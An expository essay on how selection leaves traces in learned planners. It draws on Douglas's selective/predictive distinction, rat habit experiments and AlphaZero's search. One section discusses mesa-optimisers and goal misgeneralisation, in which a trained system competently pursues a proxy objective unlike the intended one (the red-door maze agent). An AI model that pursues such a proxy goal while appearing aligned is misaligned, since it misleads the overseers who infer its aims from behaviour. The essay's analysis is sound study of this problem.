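# Traces of selection in learned planners, and what they mean for inferring goals from behaviour

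## Selected behaviour, planned behaviour and the claim that planners keep traces

Optimisation, in the broad sense common in research on AI and evolution, is any process that brings about one kind of outcome far more reliably than chance would. It can work by foresight, as when a player thinks through the consequences of a move, or by retention, as when a species comes to fit its surroundings because the variants that fitted badly died out. Most systems of interest involve both, since every known planner came out of evolution, training or some other selective process. One question in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers intend, is whether that origin leaves marks on a planner's behaviour and whether the marks mislead an observer who tries to infer its goals.

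Two programs for Connect Four show the difference. Players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns, and the first to line up four of their own discs wins. One program plays by tree search. It has the rules in its code, and before each move it works out the board that would result from a disc in each column, then the boards that could follow each possible reply, and so on. Looking four moves ahead produces up to 2,401 lines of play. The program scores the boards at the ends of these lines, assumes the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the column that guarantees the best score. Search here means generating possible courses of action and evaluating them before acting.

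The other program is a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a description of the board into a probability for each column. A rule like this, which maps what a system observes to what it does, is called a policy. The weights start out random, so the network plays randomly at first. During training, it plays many thousands of games, each ending in a numerical reward, such as 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would make the moves of won games more probable and those of lost games less probable, then shifts all the weights a little in the helpful direction. Eventually the network plays well. Networks sometimes learn to look ahead, but suppose this one has not and chooses each move directly from the current board.

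Someone who sees only the moves may be unable to tell the two programs apart. If the rules change so that a win takes five in a row, a programmer can edit one line of the search program and it will play sensibly at once, while the network will keep building fours until further training corrects it. But if nobody makes the edit, the search program will plan just as thoroughly for the old game. Its foresight is limited by its world model, the internal representation it uses to predict the effects of actions.

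### The fingerprint claim and its three warnings

Raymond Douglas, who works on agency and optimisation at the research group ACS, named the two mechanisms in *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, a short post on the forum LessWrong (12 May 2026). Predictive optimisation chooses actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. Selective optimisation produces good outcomes without foresight, by keeping or strengthening what worked.

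A table in the post sorts nine examples into selective, predictive and mixed, with similar feats in each row. Bacteria get past an antibiotic by selection, a hacker gets into a secure system by prediction, and the human talent for lying mixes the two, since evolution favoured it and people use it with forethought. In the games row, gradient descent on Atari is selective and tree search in Connect Four is predictive. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, is mixed because its policy trains on games that its search helped to produce. The last row covers ways one species shapes another: flowers and their pollinators, genetically modified crops, and dog breeding.

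It is easy to build an agent that combines selected and planned behaviour. *RL Final Project, Backgammon*, a university course page, describes an agent that considers each of its legal moves, the 21 distinct rolls the opponent might throw and every move the opponent could then make, and applies a learned estimate to the resulting positions. The look-ahead is hand-written, but it relies on the learned estimate, so any blind spot in the estimate carries over into the plan.

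Douglas generalises from such cases that "all predictive optimisers have emerged from selective optimisation and often retain some fingerprint". The claim about origins is hard to deny but tells an observer little, since it holds even for the hand-written Connect Four program, whose programmer's brain evolved. The more informative claim, that planners often retain a fingerprint, is empirical, and the post supports it with examples but no count. There is at least a simple reason to expect leftovers. Selection keeps whatever came along with success, and it puts no pressure on features that did no harm in the conditions where it took place.

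According to Douglas, treating a partly selected system as a pure predictor leads to three mistakes. One is expecting it to generalise too cleanly. A planner with a sound world model can work out what a new situation requires, whereas selected behaviour tends to do poorly outside the limited range of situations covered in training (the training distribution). This is only a tendency, since trained networks handle many inputs that were not in their training data.

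Another mistake is to assume that a system intends whatever outcomes it consistently reaches. Training on reward shapes a system to take rewarded actions, but that doesn't mean the system aims at reward. Douglas finds the same error in politics, where people correctly notice that institutions work against them but overestimate how much anyone designed them to.

The remaining mistake is to underestimate the computation behind a solution because little of it is visible. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, illustrates the scale with a combination lock of 23 lettered wheels and one correct phrase. Random guessing at one combination per second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel locks as soon as it shows the right letter, the phrase appears in about ten minutes. With *b* letters and *L* wheels, the expected number of tries is *b* to the power *L* for random guessing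 and at most about *b* times *L* when correct wheels lock. Neither the opened lock nor a trained network that answers in milliseconds shows how many spins or training games came before. Douglas suggests estimating how much selection a tradition has been through before scrapping it because nobody can justify it. Douglas elsewhere gives the example of food preparation, where people inherited techniques that worked without knowing why.

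### Planners with another objective

If selection can produce planners, it can produce planners that aim at something other than what selection rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made this possibility a central topic of alignment research. The paper distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching itself. The paper reserves "optimiser" for a system that internally searches through possibilities for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network of this kind is called a mesa-optimiser. Its objective is the mesa-objective, and the objective used in training is the base objective.

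"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Throughout training, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently head for a red object instead of a door. Researchers later called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. The paper also uses the term "behavioural objective" for what a system appears to optimise, judging by its actions. In the training mazes, the agent's behaviour fits both objectives equally well.

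Why would training build a planner at all, when it could tune reflexes? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training has a total budget *P* of optimisation to spend. Giving the network the ability to do an amount *x* of search for itself costs *f(x)*. The rest of the budget, spread over all the situations, tunes reflexes. Each situation then receives

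(*P* − *f(x)*)/*N* + *x*

and training does best with the *x* that makes this largest. If each extra unit of inner search costs more than the last, that means adding search until the next unit would cost *N*. The more varied the environment, the more it pays to build in search, because the network can direct all of its search at the situation in hand while pre-tuned reflexes must share the budget. The model ignores running time, and the same authors note that a penalty on slow computation pushes the other way. Others doubt the pull towards search, among them the forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, which takes up a companion argument that a planner is a compressed form of a complicated policy.

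A planner's objective might be wrong because training selects for outputs, regardless of the aim behind them. Pursuing a proxy can even be more efficient than pursuing the intended objective. A child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers the odds of reproducing twenty years later. A dislike of pain produces the same behaviour with far less reasoning, as long as the link between pain and reproduction holds.

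### Is prediction just selection indoors?

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), written in response to a forum version of that work, draws a different distinction. A selection process can try many candidates, get feedback on each, and output only the best. The main example is simulated annealing, a standard algorithm that improves a solution by repeated random changes. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world, and every decision along it counts. Under this distinction, Connect Four's tree search is selection because it examines many moves and discards most of them, although Douglas classes it as prediction. The program as a whole is a controller because it plays each real game once. Demski observes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

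The scheme also loosens the 2019 definition of an optimiser. Demski arranges a bottle cap, a thermostat, a plant, a guided missile and a chess program in a series, and suggests that something agent-like appears before the chess program, in systems that steer towards outcomes without explicit search. That is a good reason to define a goal behaviourally, as an outcome that a system adjusts its actions to reach when circumstances change. Having a goal in this sense does not imply being conscious.

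Demski's analysis sharpens an objection that a reader raised under Douglas's post, that prediction is itself selection because a predictor considers several hypotheses and keeps the ones that fit. This is often an accurate description of the machinery. Another reader replied that a predictive optimiser may well contain selective parts, but differs in having beliefs about external reality among its parts. Demski describes the difference as one between map and territory. Evolution tests organisms in the world, where the ones that fail die, while a tree search tests moves in a model, so the moves it rejects are never made. The distinction survives the objection because a planner can reject a bad action it has never tried, which keeping what worked before cannot achieve alone.

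Prediction alone is not enough, though. Douglas discusses decision transformers, which are networks trained on recorded play. Given a desired result, such as a win, the network produces the action it predicts for a player who got that result. It does not compare the consequences of its options, and it does not reliably pick the action most likely to bring about the win.

### Whether gradient descent selects

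The dispute over training is harder to settle. A commenter under the same post saw no selection in gradient descent because evolution culls a varied population, whereas gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no rejection and no real competition. Someone replied that the candidates are the possible small steps. The weights could move in any direction, and gradient descent uses the local slope to select the step that most reduces the loss, the measure of error in training, with little or no foresight.

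*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) gives mathematical support for the reply. It analyses a method that mutates a network's weights at random and keeps or rejects mutations according to their effect on the loss. It proves that as the mutations become very small, the method becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added, and that the noise drops out when averaged over many runs. Intuitively, a small mutation that lowers the loss is more likely to be kept than one that raises it, so the kept mutations move the weights downhill on average. In simulations, the match also appeared with mutations of finite size, in shallow and deep networks.

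Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, gets to a common form from the side of biology. Frank writes any update to a set of parameters θ as

Δθ = **M** **f** + **b** + **ξ**

where **f** is the slope of performance, **M** rescales the step, **b** collects influences such as momentum, and **ξ** is noise. In a population **M** records how traits vary together, so selection cannot move a trait that does not vary. As the population narrows to a point, the equation turns into an update of a single network. Frank describes the law as a notational partition of change, and that limits what it can prove: two processes may share the form and still leave different products.

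Selection, as Arthur defines it, does not require a population. It requires only that a thing's features vary at random, that some of its states last longer than others, and that variation stays below the rate at which it would wipe out earlier gains. A single lock can meet these conditions. Gradient descent does not fit easily with the condition of random variation, because it computes its direction, but Arthur does count neural networks as a case. Some training explicitly discards failed attempts. In the family of methods that *Iterative RandOpt* describes, attempts that pass a test get a reward of 1, the rest get 0, and the model trains on the ones that passed.

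Hubinger and colleagues point out that evolution acts on DNA, which builds a brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets each weight directly. The sceptical commenter also cited work in which evolutionary methods and gradient descent left language models with different behaviour. So it would be rash to assume that networks share a particular quirk of animals. But the fingerprint claim requires only a process that strengthens what worked on past cases and cannot take new ones into account, and gradient descent is such a process, whatever it is called.

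### Traces in competence, habits and goals

A trace of selection, or "fingerprint", is a feature of a system that would be different if selection had gone differently, and that the system's apparent goal does not explain. For example, a strong Connect Four network will open in the centre column, from which perfect play wins. This opening is not a trace, because almost any training that produced strong play would produce it, and the aim of winning explains it.

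Suppose instead that the network's training opponents hardly ever built diagonals, and that it now misses diagonal threats. This is a trace in competence, because the network still plays to win but fails in positions it rarely met in training. A trace in habit would be a preference that neither helps nor harms its play. For example, the network might always take the left of two equally good columns because left-hand moves happened to feature in its early wins. The maze agent that heads for red objects would show a trace in goals, provided that it really steers towards them.

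Checking that proviso takes an experiment, because a single run to a red object could also come from a habit of turning down certain corridors or a failure to recognise a blue door. Moving the object and blocking the usual route helps to tell these explanations apart. An agent acting from habit will take the old turns, and one that cannot recognise blue doors has no reason to follow the red object to its new place. An agent whose goal is the red object will find another route to it. The distinction matters as systems improve, because better perception or deeper search may fix a gap in competence but will make an agent with the wrong goal reach the wrong object more often.

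## Animals and people: inherited drives, and a laboratory test for habit

People are a natural first case because they plan and selection produced them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, which writers on AI alignment often cite, takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. In their view, organisms carry out adaptations that served their ancestors and do not pursue the spread of their genes as such. Yudkowsky's example is the taste for sugar and fat, which were scarce and vital fifty thousand years ago. Liking them led people to calories. Today, someone who deliberately aimed to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving, but most people eat cookies, and some go to a lot of trouble to get them.

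People can plan competently to satisfy inherited drives. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that evolution gave its author hunger but not the behaviour of opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese, which the author had to work out. Yudkowsky follows a similar chain from the desire for chocolate to a plan for getting some, then to eating it, gaining weight, going on fewer dates and having fewer children. The planning in this chain is competent, but its goal no longer promotes reproduction.

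The same idea explains why birth control is popular, a question that a reader of the essay raised. Birth control is better evidence for the idea than cookies are. Someone who eats too much sugar might be trying to maximise reproduction but have a faulty world model, because they know nothing about nutrition. People who use contraception usually know exactly what it prevents, and they use foresight to have sex without the result that made selection favour the sex drive. Some contraception does serve reproduction, for example by spacing births so that each child gets more care, but that doesn't explain why some people use it all their lives to avoid having children.

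An observer of ancestral humans would have found it very hard to tell whether people want sweet and fatty food, or want descendants and choose food accordingly. When the choices are leaves, apples and roast rabbit, and starvation is never far off, both hypotheses predict that people will take the apple over the leaves. If each gives that choice a probability of 95%, seeing it a thousand times leaves the odds between them unchanged. To distinguish them, the observer needs a food that is sweet but useless, such as a calorie-free sweetener that people have had the chance to learn doesn't nourish them. According to LessWrong's *Adaptation executors*, if tastes tracked fitness, people on a modern diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

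### Spoiling the reward

Researchers cannot rerun human evolution with sweeteners available, but they can choose which behaviour to reward in a laboratory animal and later change the reward's value. The selection then happens within one animal's lifetime. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that reward strengthens the link between a situation and whatever the animal did in it. An animal that learned only in this way would not need to know what its actions bring about.

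A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects and wants the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) compares a person who turns on a light in order to read with one who flicks the switch on entering any dark room, and may keep doing so after the switch breaks. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit.

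Outcome devaluation is the standard test of whether a rat presses a lever for the food or out of habit. After the rat has learned to press, the experimenter lets it eat the food without the lever present and injects it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so the rat comes to dislike the food. Some experiments instead feed the animal until it has had enough. Back at the lever, a rat that presses for the food should now press less than a rat whose food is still good, while a rat that presses out of habit should keep pressing as before.

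No food can arrive during this test, because otherwise even a rat acting out of habit would soon get a nauseating pellet and learn to stop. The experimenter brings the food back only afterwards, to check that the rat had come to dislike it. Some tests on language models use similar logic.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another for free. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. Both groups had therefore eaten both foods and been ill, and differed only in which food they had an aversion to. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. The result held in two experiments, one that presented the foods on separate days and one that alternated them within each session. Later tests confirmed that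 the two aversions were about equally strong.

Pressing the lever had never made these rats ill, so to press less, they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. That counts as prediction in a modest sense, and Thorndike's mechanism alone cannot produce it.

### How training history changes the answer

According to Nelson, the rats in those experiments had earned only about 100 rewards. Adams had found the opposite a year earlier. After five days of training that mostly rewarded presses on a timed schedule, rats with an aversion to the food pressed as much as the others until the food came back. In 1982 Adams tested directly whether the amount of training mattered, rewarding every press and stopping at either 100 or 500 rewards. Devaluation reduced pressing after 100 rewards but made no detectable difference after 500, even though both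 groups had learned to dislike the food.

More experiments followed, and they complicated the idea that repetition breeds habit. The table gives the main results that Nelson reviews.

| Training before the food was spoiled | Did the rats press less? |
|---|---|
| 100 rewards, one for every press | Yes |
| 500 rewards, one for every press | No |
| 100 rewards for about 500 presses, over 2 days | Yes |
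| 100 rewards for about 500 presses, over 10 days | No |
| Rewards that depended on the number of presses | Yes |
| Rewards that depended mainly on the time elapsed | No |
| Extended training with several responses and two rewards | Yes |

Rats that had made the same number of presses for the same number of rewards reacted differently to devaluation depending on whether training took two days or ten. Adams also gave some rats a lot of free food with the lever withdrawn, then trained them for no more presses than a group that had remained sensitive to devaluation. The rats given free food kept pressing after the food was devalued, so both repetition and exposure to the reward contribute to habit.

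The reward schedule matters too. When every few presses earn a reward, pressing faster brings more food, so the rat keeps getting evidence that its behaviour makes a difference. When a new reward becomes available only after some time has passed, extra presses achieve little. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that training on this timed schedule made pressing insensitive to devaluation sooner, even when they matched the groups for the chance that a press would earn a reward or for the time between rewards.

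These are traces of selection in a very small system. An observer who saw only a well-trained rat pressing a lever for good food could not tell which schedule had trained it, yet the schedule affects what the rat will do when the food goes bad. A habit can even work against the animal. In a 1998 experiment, Dickinson and colleagues delivered sugar solution at intervals but delayed it whenever the rat pressed one of two levers. Rats that had earlier earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to press that lever less, while rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing both.

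Animals seem to keep what they know after a habit forms, however. Nelson found that heavily trained rats became sensitive to the food's value again when the schedule or the size of the reward changed. Nelson proposes that habits control behaviour once its relation to reward has become predictable, and stop controlling it when that relation is no longer predictable.

### Cached values and forward planning

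*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) offers an explanation of why a brain that can plan would hand control to something less flexible. It draws on reinforcement learning, the theory of how to learn from reward, and proposes two controllers. One plans by tree search, like the first Connect Four program. The other stores, or caches, a single number for each action in each situation, the reward that has tended to follow in the long run.

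A simplified version of their lever task has two steps. Pressing delivers a pellet to a tray, and going to the tray gets the pellet eaten. Let an eaten pellet be worth 1. A planner that has learned both links multiplies the chance that a press delivers a pellet, the chance that a visit to the tray gets it eaten, and the pellet's worth:

1 × 1 × 1 = 1

The caching controller starts with a stored value of 0 for both pressing and visiting the tray. Suppose that after each action it moves that action's value halfway towards the value of what came next. On the first trial, pressing leads to a tray visit still valued at 0, so pressing stays at 0, while eating raises the tray visit to 0.5. On the second trial, pressing rises to 0.25 and the tray visit to 0.75. On the third, they reach 0.5 and 0.875. After long training, both are close to 1.

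Now the rat gets sick from the pellets away from the lever, and their worth drops to 0. The planner's calculation becomes

1 × 1 × 0 = 0

and pressing has lost its point. The cached number for pressing is still 1. It changes only after a press, and the rat has not pressed anything. Once the test begins, each press that brings no food halves the number, to 0.5 and then 0.25, but the same happens in rats whose food was never spoiled, so the two groups look alike. If the experimenter brings the pellets back, the value of visiting the tray falls first and drags the value of pressing down after it. This is why the check with real food can reveal an aversion that the test without food did not.

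When the controllers disagree, the model follows the one whose estimate is less uncertain. Early in training that is the planner, because a single observation about one link immediately improves its estimate for every action that leads there, whereas cached values update only one step back at a time. With more experience the cached values become reliable. The planner improves too, but each step of look-ahead adds some error, while looking up a stored value adds almost none. In the simulations, the cache took control of the lever press after enough training, but the planner kept control of the visit to the tray, which is only one step from the food.

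Daw and colleagues also reproduced the effect of offering two actions for two different rewards. Each action then gets less experience, so the cached values never become reliable enough to take control, and behaviour stays sensitive to devaluation, as it did in rats. Evidence from brain damage supports the idea of separate controllers. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, still respond to devaluation after heavy training, while rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex fail to respond even after moderate training.

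The model was built to explain existing results, and it aims to reproduce their general pattern rather than the exact numbers. It depends heavily on the assumption that look-ahead adds error, without which control of the lever press would not pass to the cache in these simulations. The evidence that tray visits stay goal-directed is also weaker than the evidence about levers, as the authors acknowledge.

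In this model both controllers estimate the same future reward, but the cache holds an old estimate, so a habit is not a rival goal. The overtrained rat doesn't want the sickening pellets and will eat fewer of them if they appear. An observer who concluded from its pressing that it still valued them would be wrong. But the two controllers need not be fully separate. Daw and colleagues note that reinforcement learning programs commonly search part of the way and use cached values for the rest, as the backgammon agent does, so an out-of-date value can mislead a plan just as a blind spot can.

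### The difficulty of overtraining people

The effect of training seen in rats has proved hard to show in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, over one day or three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they had had enough. The three-day group cut back less on pressing for that snack. However, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training.

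In one of these, students pressed a foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist, for either 6 or 99 trials, before the experimenters disconnected one of the electrodes. In two others, which closely followed Tricomi's procedure, the three-day groups averaged 8,642 and 11,407 presses, against 1,897 and 2,105 for the one-day groups. All groups tended to press less for the snack they had already filled up on, and the longer training made no clear difference. The data from each replication were almost four times as probable if training length had no effect on this adjustment as if it did.

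*Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, reached the same result. It included more than 300 participants across four laboratories, with the main analysis fixed in advance, and found no reliable effect of training at any site. A later exploratory analysis suggested that less stressed people became more habitual with training, while highly stressed people were habitual from the start. That could explain some of the disagreement, but because the analysis was exploratory, the pattern needs a separate test.

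*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports one notable success. It used a phone-app game to fit training into people's daily lives, and longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation. Oddly, the most engaged players, who got more training and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. An exploratory analysis also linked cached learning with goal-directed behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with simply equating caching with habit.

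Persistence can have causes other than habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits, since someone who still wants the popcorn a little has a reason to press for it. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports that people in one devaluation procedure had knowledge of outcomes that could have guided their seemingly habitual choices. Using a different test does not resolve the problem. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports no sign of habit from a procedure in which responding prevents the reward.

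De Wit and colleagues found that people often kept pressing for snacks they no longer wanted, so these results don't show that people lack habits. But more training did not increase this pressing, and it is unsafe to assume that a few thousand repetitions turn a person's plan into a reflex just because a few hundred rewards can do so in a rat.

### Does evolution tell us anything about training?

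Critics of the evolutionary argument say that it compares training to the wrong process. Evolution gives people a learning system and some innate drives, but people acquire most of their particular goals through experience. Someone likes ice cream because they ate it and found it rewarding. On this view, evolution resembles an engineer choosing a network's design and training settings, and training corresponds to a single lifetime. The gap between human desires and reproductive success would then be poor evidence of a gap between a network's goals and its training reward.

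The criticism is based on a real difference, which is that genes shape brains indirectly. Yudkowsky does recognise learning within a lifetime in his essay, where he describes the taste bud as a sensor wired to reinforcement circuitry that makes a person want more of what they just ate. This description is biologically correct, but it doesn't show which biological process corresponds to training.

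The best reply is to accept the criticism and move the analogy down a level. Imagine that an engineer had designed human drives by hand to get people to reproduce on the savannah. The engineer installs pain to prevent injury, a taste for sugar and an urge to explore, checks that the design works, and leaves people alone for a hundred thousand years. They end up drinking cola, satisfying the urge to explore with video games, and taking drugs to suppress the appetite the engineer gave them. The drives correspond to the reward in training, and a human life to the training run. Each person learned from the rewards the engineer specified, but the outcome would still have surprised the engineer.

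*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern, describes a similar general arrangement in which a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, constrains a faster inner learner that may be misguided. Neither version of the analogy gives the probability that a particular network will acquire the wrong goal, but Douglas's narrower warning against inferring a system's aims from its rewards still holds. The rats, unlike the thought experiment, were trained within their lifetimes under conditions the experimenters controlled. They are evidence that past rewards can keep influencing behaviour after the reward has lost its value, though not that training gave them a new goal.

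The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition will give AI systems the selfishness typical of evolved creatures. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that selection by people with foresight is closer to domestication, in which breeders can choose animals for docility. They accept that the danger would be real if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human control. Their argument is a reason not to assume that AI will have the vices of wild animals, but breeding leaves traces in behaviour just as natural selection does. Unlike natural selection, breeders can test an animal in new conditions before relying on it, as the experimenters did with their rats, but this helps only with conditions they have thought to try.

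## AlphaZero: how a trained network steers its search

AlphaZero has separate pieces of software for habit and planning, which are hard to separate in a rat's brain. Its habits are in a neural network shaped by training, and a hand-written tree search uses that network to plan. This makes it possible to calculate how much the network influences the plan. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each of AlphaZero's three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that the chess copy started with random play and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

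### The training loop

The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is a set of move priors, the probabilities it gives to the possible moves before any search. The other is a value that estimates how the game will end for the player to move, from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). Before training, both outputs are close to meaningless.

AlphaZero then plays against itself, running 800 simulations before each move. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves through positions already examined until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position, and the program adds the result to the running average for every move along the line, switching the sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. If the line reaches the end of the game, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's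 estimate. By the end of the search, some moves have had hundreds of visits and others none. During training, the program picks a move at random with probability proportional to its visits, while in matches it plays the most visited move.

After the game, each position has two training targets: the share of visits that went to each move, and the final result. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce

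(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is the result of the game, *v* is the value the network predicted, π(*a*) is the share of visits for move *a*, and *p*(*a*) is its move prior. The first term shrinks as the predicted result gets closer to the real one. The second is smallest when the move priors match the visit shares. A better network makes for a stronger search, and a stronger search produces better targets for the network. In chess, this cycle ran through 44 million games in nine hours. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that AlphaZero generalises, as its own teacher.

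In Douglas's terms, the search is predictive and the training is selective. AlphaGo Zero's training included an explicit contest, in which each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped the contest and continually updates one network.

### Choosing which moves to examine

At every position along a simulation, the program follows the move *a* with the highest score on this formula:

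*Q*(*a*) + *c* *P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average result of the simulations that took move *a*, or 0 if none has. *P*(*a*) is the move prior. *n*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have taken the move from this position, *N* is the total for all moves, and *c* is a constant that controls how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves with a high move prior and few visits. A move's bonus grows slowly while the search visits other moves, because those visits increase *N*.

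Suppose a familiar move has a move prior of 0.9 and a value that has settled at 0.3, a modest advantage. Another move wins on the spot, but no simulation has tried it, so its *Q* is 0. Set *c* to 1.25 and ignore all the other moves. After *N* simulations, all of them through the familiar move, the scores are:

- familiar move: 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.9 × √*N* / (1 + *N*)
- winning move: 0 + 1.25 × *P* × √*N*

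If the winning move has a move prior of 0.1, the scores are almost level after 19 simulations. After 20, the winning move leads by 0.559 to 0.540, so the next simulation follows it and reaches a win. The move's *Q* jumps to 1, and by the end of an 800-simulation search it has about 755 visits. Training then pushes its move prior from 0.1 towards 0.94.

If the winning move has a move prior of 0.001, the search first tries it after about 59,400 simulations. The move would need roughly as many again to become the most visited, which is the one AlphaZero plays in a match. An 800-simulation search never tries it, so its share of the visits is zero and training lowers its move prior further. For the search to try the move within 800 simulations, the move prior must be at least about 0.0096.

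This is a trace of selection in the program's competence. The program chooses between moves by their expected results, but its training has determined which moves it compares. Someone who saw it pass up an immediate win might wrongly conclude that it was not trying to win.

Root noise is one feature of the real programs that makes such oversights less likely. During self-play, AlphaZero replaces a quarter of each move prior at the current position, the root of the search tree, with a random number. In chess, a few moves get large random numbers and most get almost zero. In a position with 30 legal moves, the noise lifts a move prior of 0.001 over the cut-off in roughly one search out of four. If a search finds the win this way, training can then raise the move prior, so that later searches can find the move without help from the noise.

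The noise has no effect on positions deeper in the tree, so the program can still miss a strong reply by the opponent. But every position that comes up in a self-play game becomes the root of a search, which gives training many chances to correct the network, though not for positions that self-play never reaches.

The other feature is a larger *c* in longer searches, which strengthens the bonus for neglected moves. Grill and colleagues (2020) note in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that *c* varies slowly with the number of visits in MuZero, a later program that searches in a learned model of the game. Doubling *c* to 2.5 in the example would cut the wait from 59,400 simulations to about 16,000. But a *c* that grows slowly makes little difference within 800 simulations.

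### How quickly the move priors lose influence

DeepMind designed the selection formula by hand. Grill and colleagues later showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Let *y* be a way of dividing the visits among the moves, and let *q*(*a*) be the search's current estimate of each move's value. The visit shares then approximate the *y* that maximises

Σ *q*(*a*) *y*(*a*) − λ KL(*P*, *y*)

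where

KL(*P*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*a*) log(*P*(*a*)/*y*(*a*)) and λ = *c*√*N* / (|*A*| + *N*).

The first part is the average value of the moves, weighted by their visits. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the visit shares depart from the move priors, and is zero when they are identical. |*A*| is the number of legal moves. The search therefore trades value against a penalty for departing from the priors the network learned in training, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

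The proof shows that each simulation goes to the move for which an extra visit would increase this quantity fastest. If the best division of visits stays fixed during the search, no move's actual share can differ from its ideal share by more than (|*A*| − 1)/(|*A*| + *N*). (To avoid dividing by zero, the analysis counts one extra visit for every move.)

For a sense of the speed, take a position with two legal moves and *c* again at 1.25. The network gives the worse move a move prior of 0.9 and the better one 0.1. The search has estimated their values correctly, at 0.3 and 0.4. Solving the formula gives these results:

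| Simulations | Weight of the penalty (λ) | Ideal share of visits for the better move |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.136 | 23% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 63% |
| 8,000 | 0.014 | 88% |
| 80,000 | 0.004 | 96% |

After 80 simulations the program would still play the worse move, even though its own estimates favour the other. In long searches the penalty is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of simulations, so making the penalty ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much search.

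Two kinds of influence do not fade in this smooth way. First, the formula uses the values that the search has estimated so far, and the estimate for an untried move is the placeholder 0. The true value of the neglected winning move from the earlier example therefore has no effect until a simulation reaches that move. Second, if all the moves are equally good, the first part of the formula is the same for every division of the visits, so the best choice is to match the move priors exactly, however long the search runs.

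The same team confirmed the problem with short searches by testing a version of MuZero that used the exact solution of the formula instead of visit shares. They used the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has up to 18 possible actions. With five simulations per move, too few to try every action, the changed version did much better than the original. From about 24 simulations, the two performed similarly.

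### Different runs, different openings

Chess positions can have several equally good moves, so training can leave habits that search does not correct. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, saved copies of the network throughout a million steps of training and examined their move priors without search. For about 25,000 steps, the network gave White's 20 possible first moves almost equal priors. Between roughly 10,000 and 30,000 steps, it learned what the pieces are worth. Recognisable openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, and the network came to favour the most popular human first move, advancing the king's pawn two squares, within a span of about 10,000 steps.

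Nearly all the earliest recorded human games begin with the king's pawn, and other first moves became common over the following centuries. AlphaZero instead began by playing all 20 possible first moves about equally often, then narrowed its choices during training. The team measured the spread of first moves as entropy, which is 0 bits when the same move is always played and 4.32 bits when all 20 are played equally often. For human games, it rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. In three AlphaZero runs, it fell from 4.32 to between 2.76 and 3.02. The trends are opposite, although the final levels are not directly comparable because self-play deliberately adds randomness.

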